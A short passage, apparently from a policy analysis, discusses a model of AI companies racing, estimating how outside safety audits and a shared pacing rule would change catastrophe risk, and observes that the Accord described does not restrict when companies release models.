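The audits could still make the race less dangerous. Suppose they led every company in Gan's model to raise the share of its computing used for safety from 5% to 25%. The chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to about 54%. The companies would also race harder, using 75% of their computing for more capable models instead of 50%, because racing would be less risky for them. With a common rule on pace as well, the same share for safety would lower the chance of catastrophe to about 4%.

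Gan's model leaves out how an auditor might affect a particular launch. An outside evaluator who finds a serious fault a week before release could make going ahead embarrassing for the company, even without the legal power to stop it. In March 2023, Google launched Bard against the recommendation of its own reviewers, who lacked that independence.

The companies may use their regular meetings to define some of the undefined terms, but nothing in the Accord stops any of them from releasing its next model whenever it likes.
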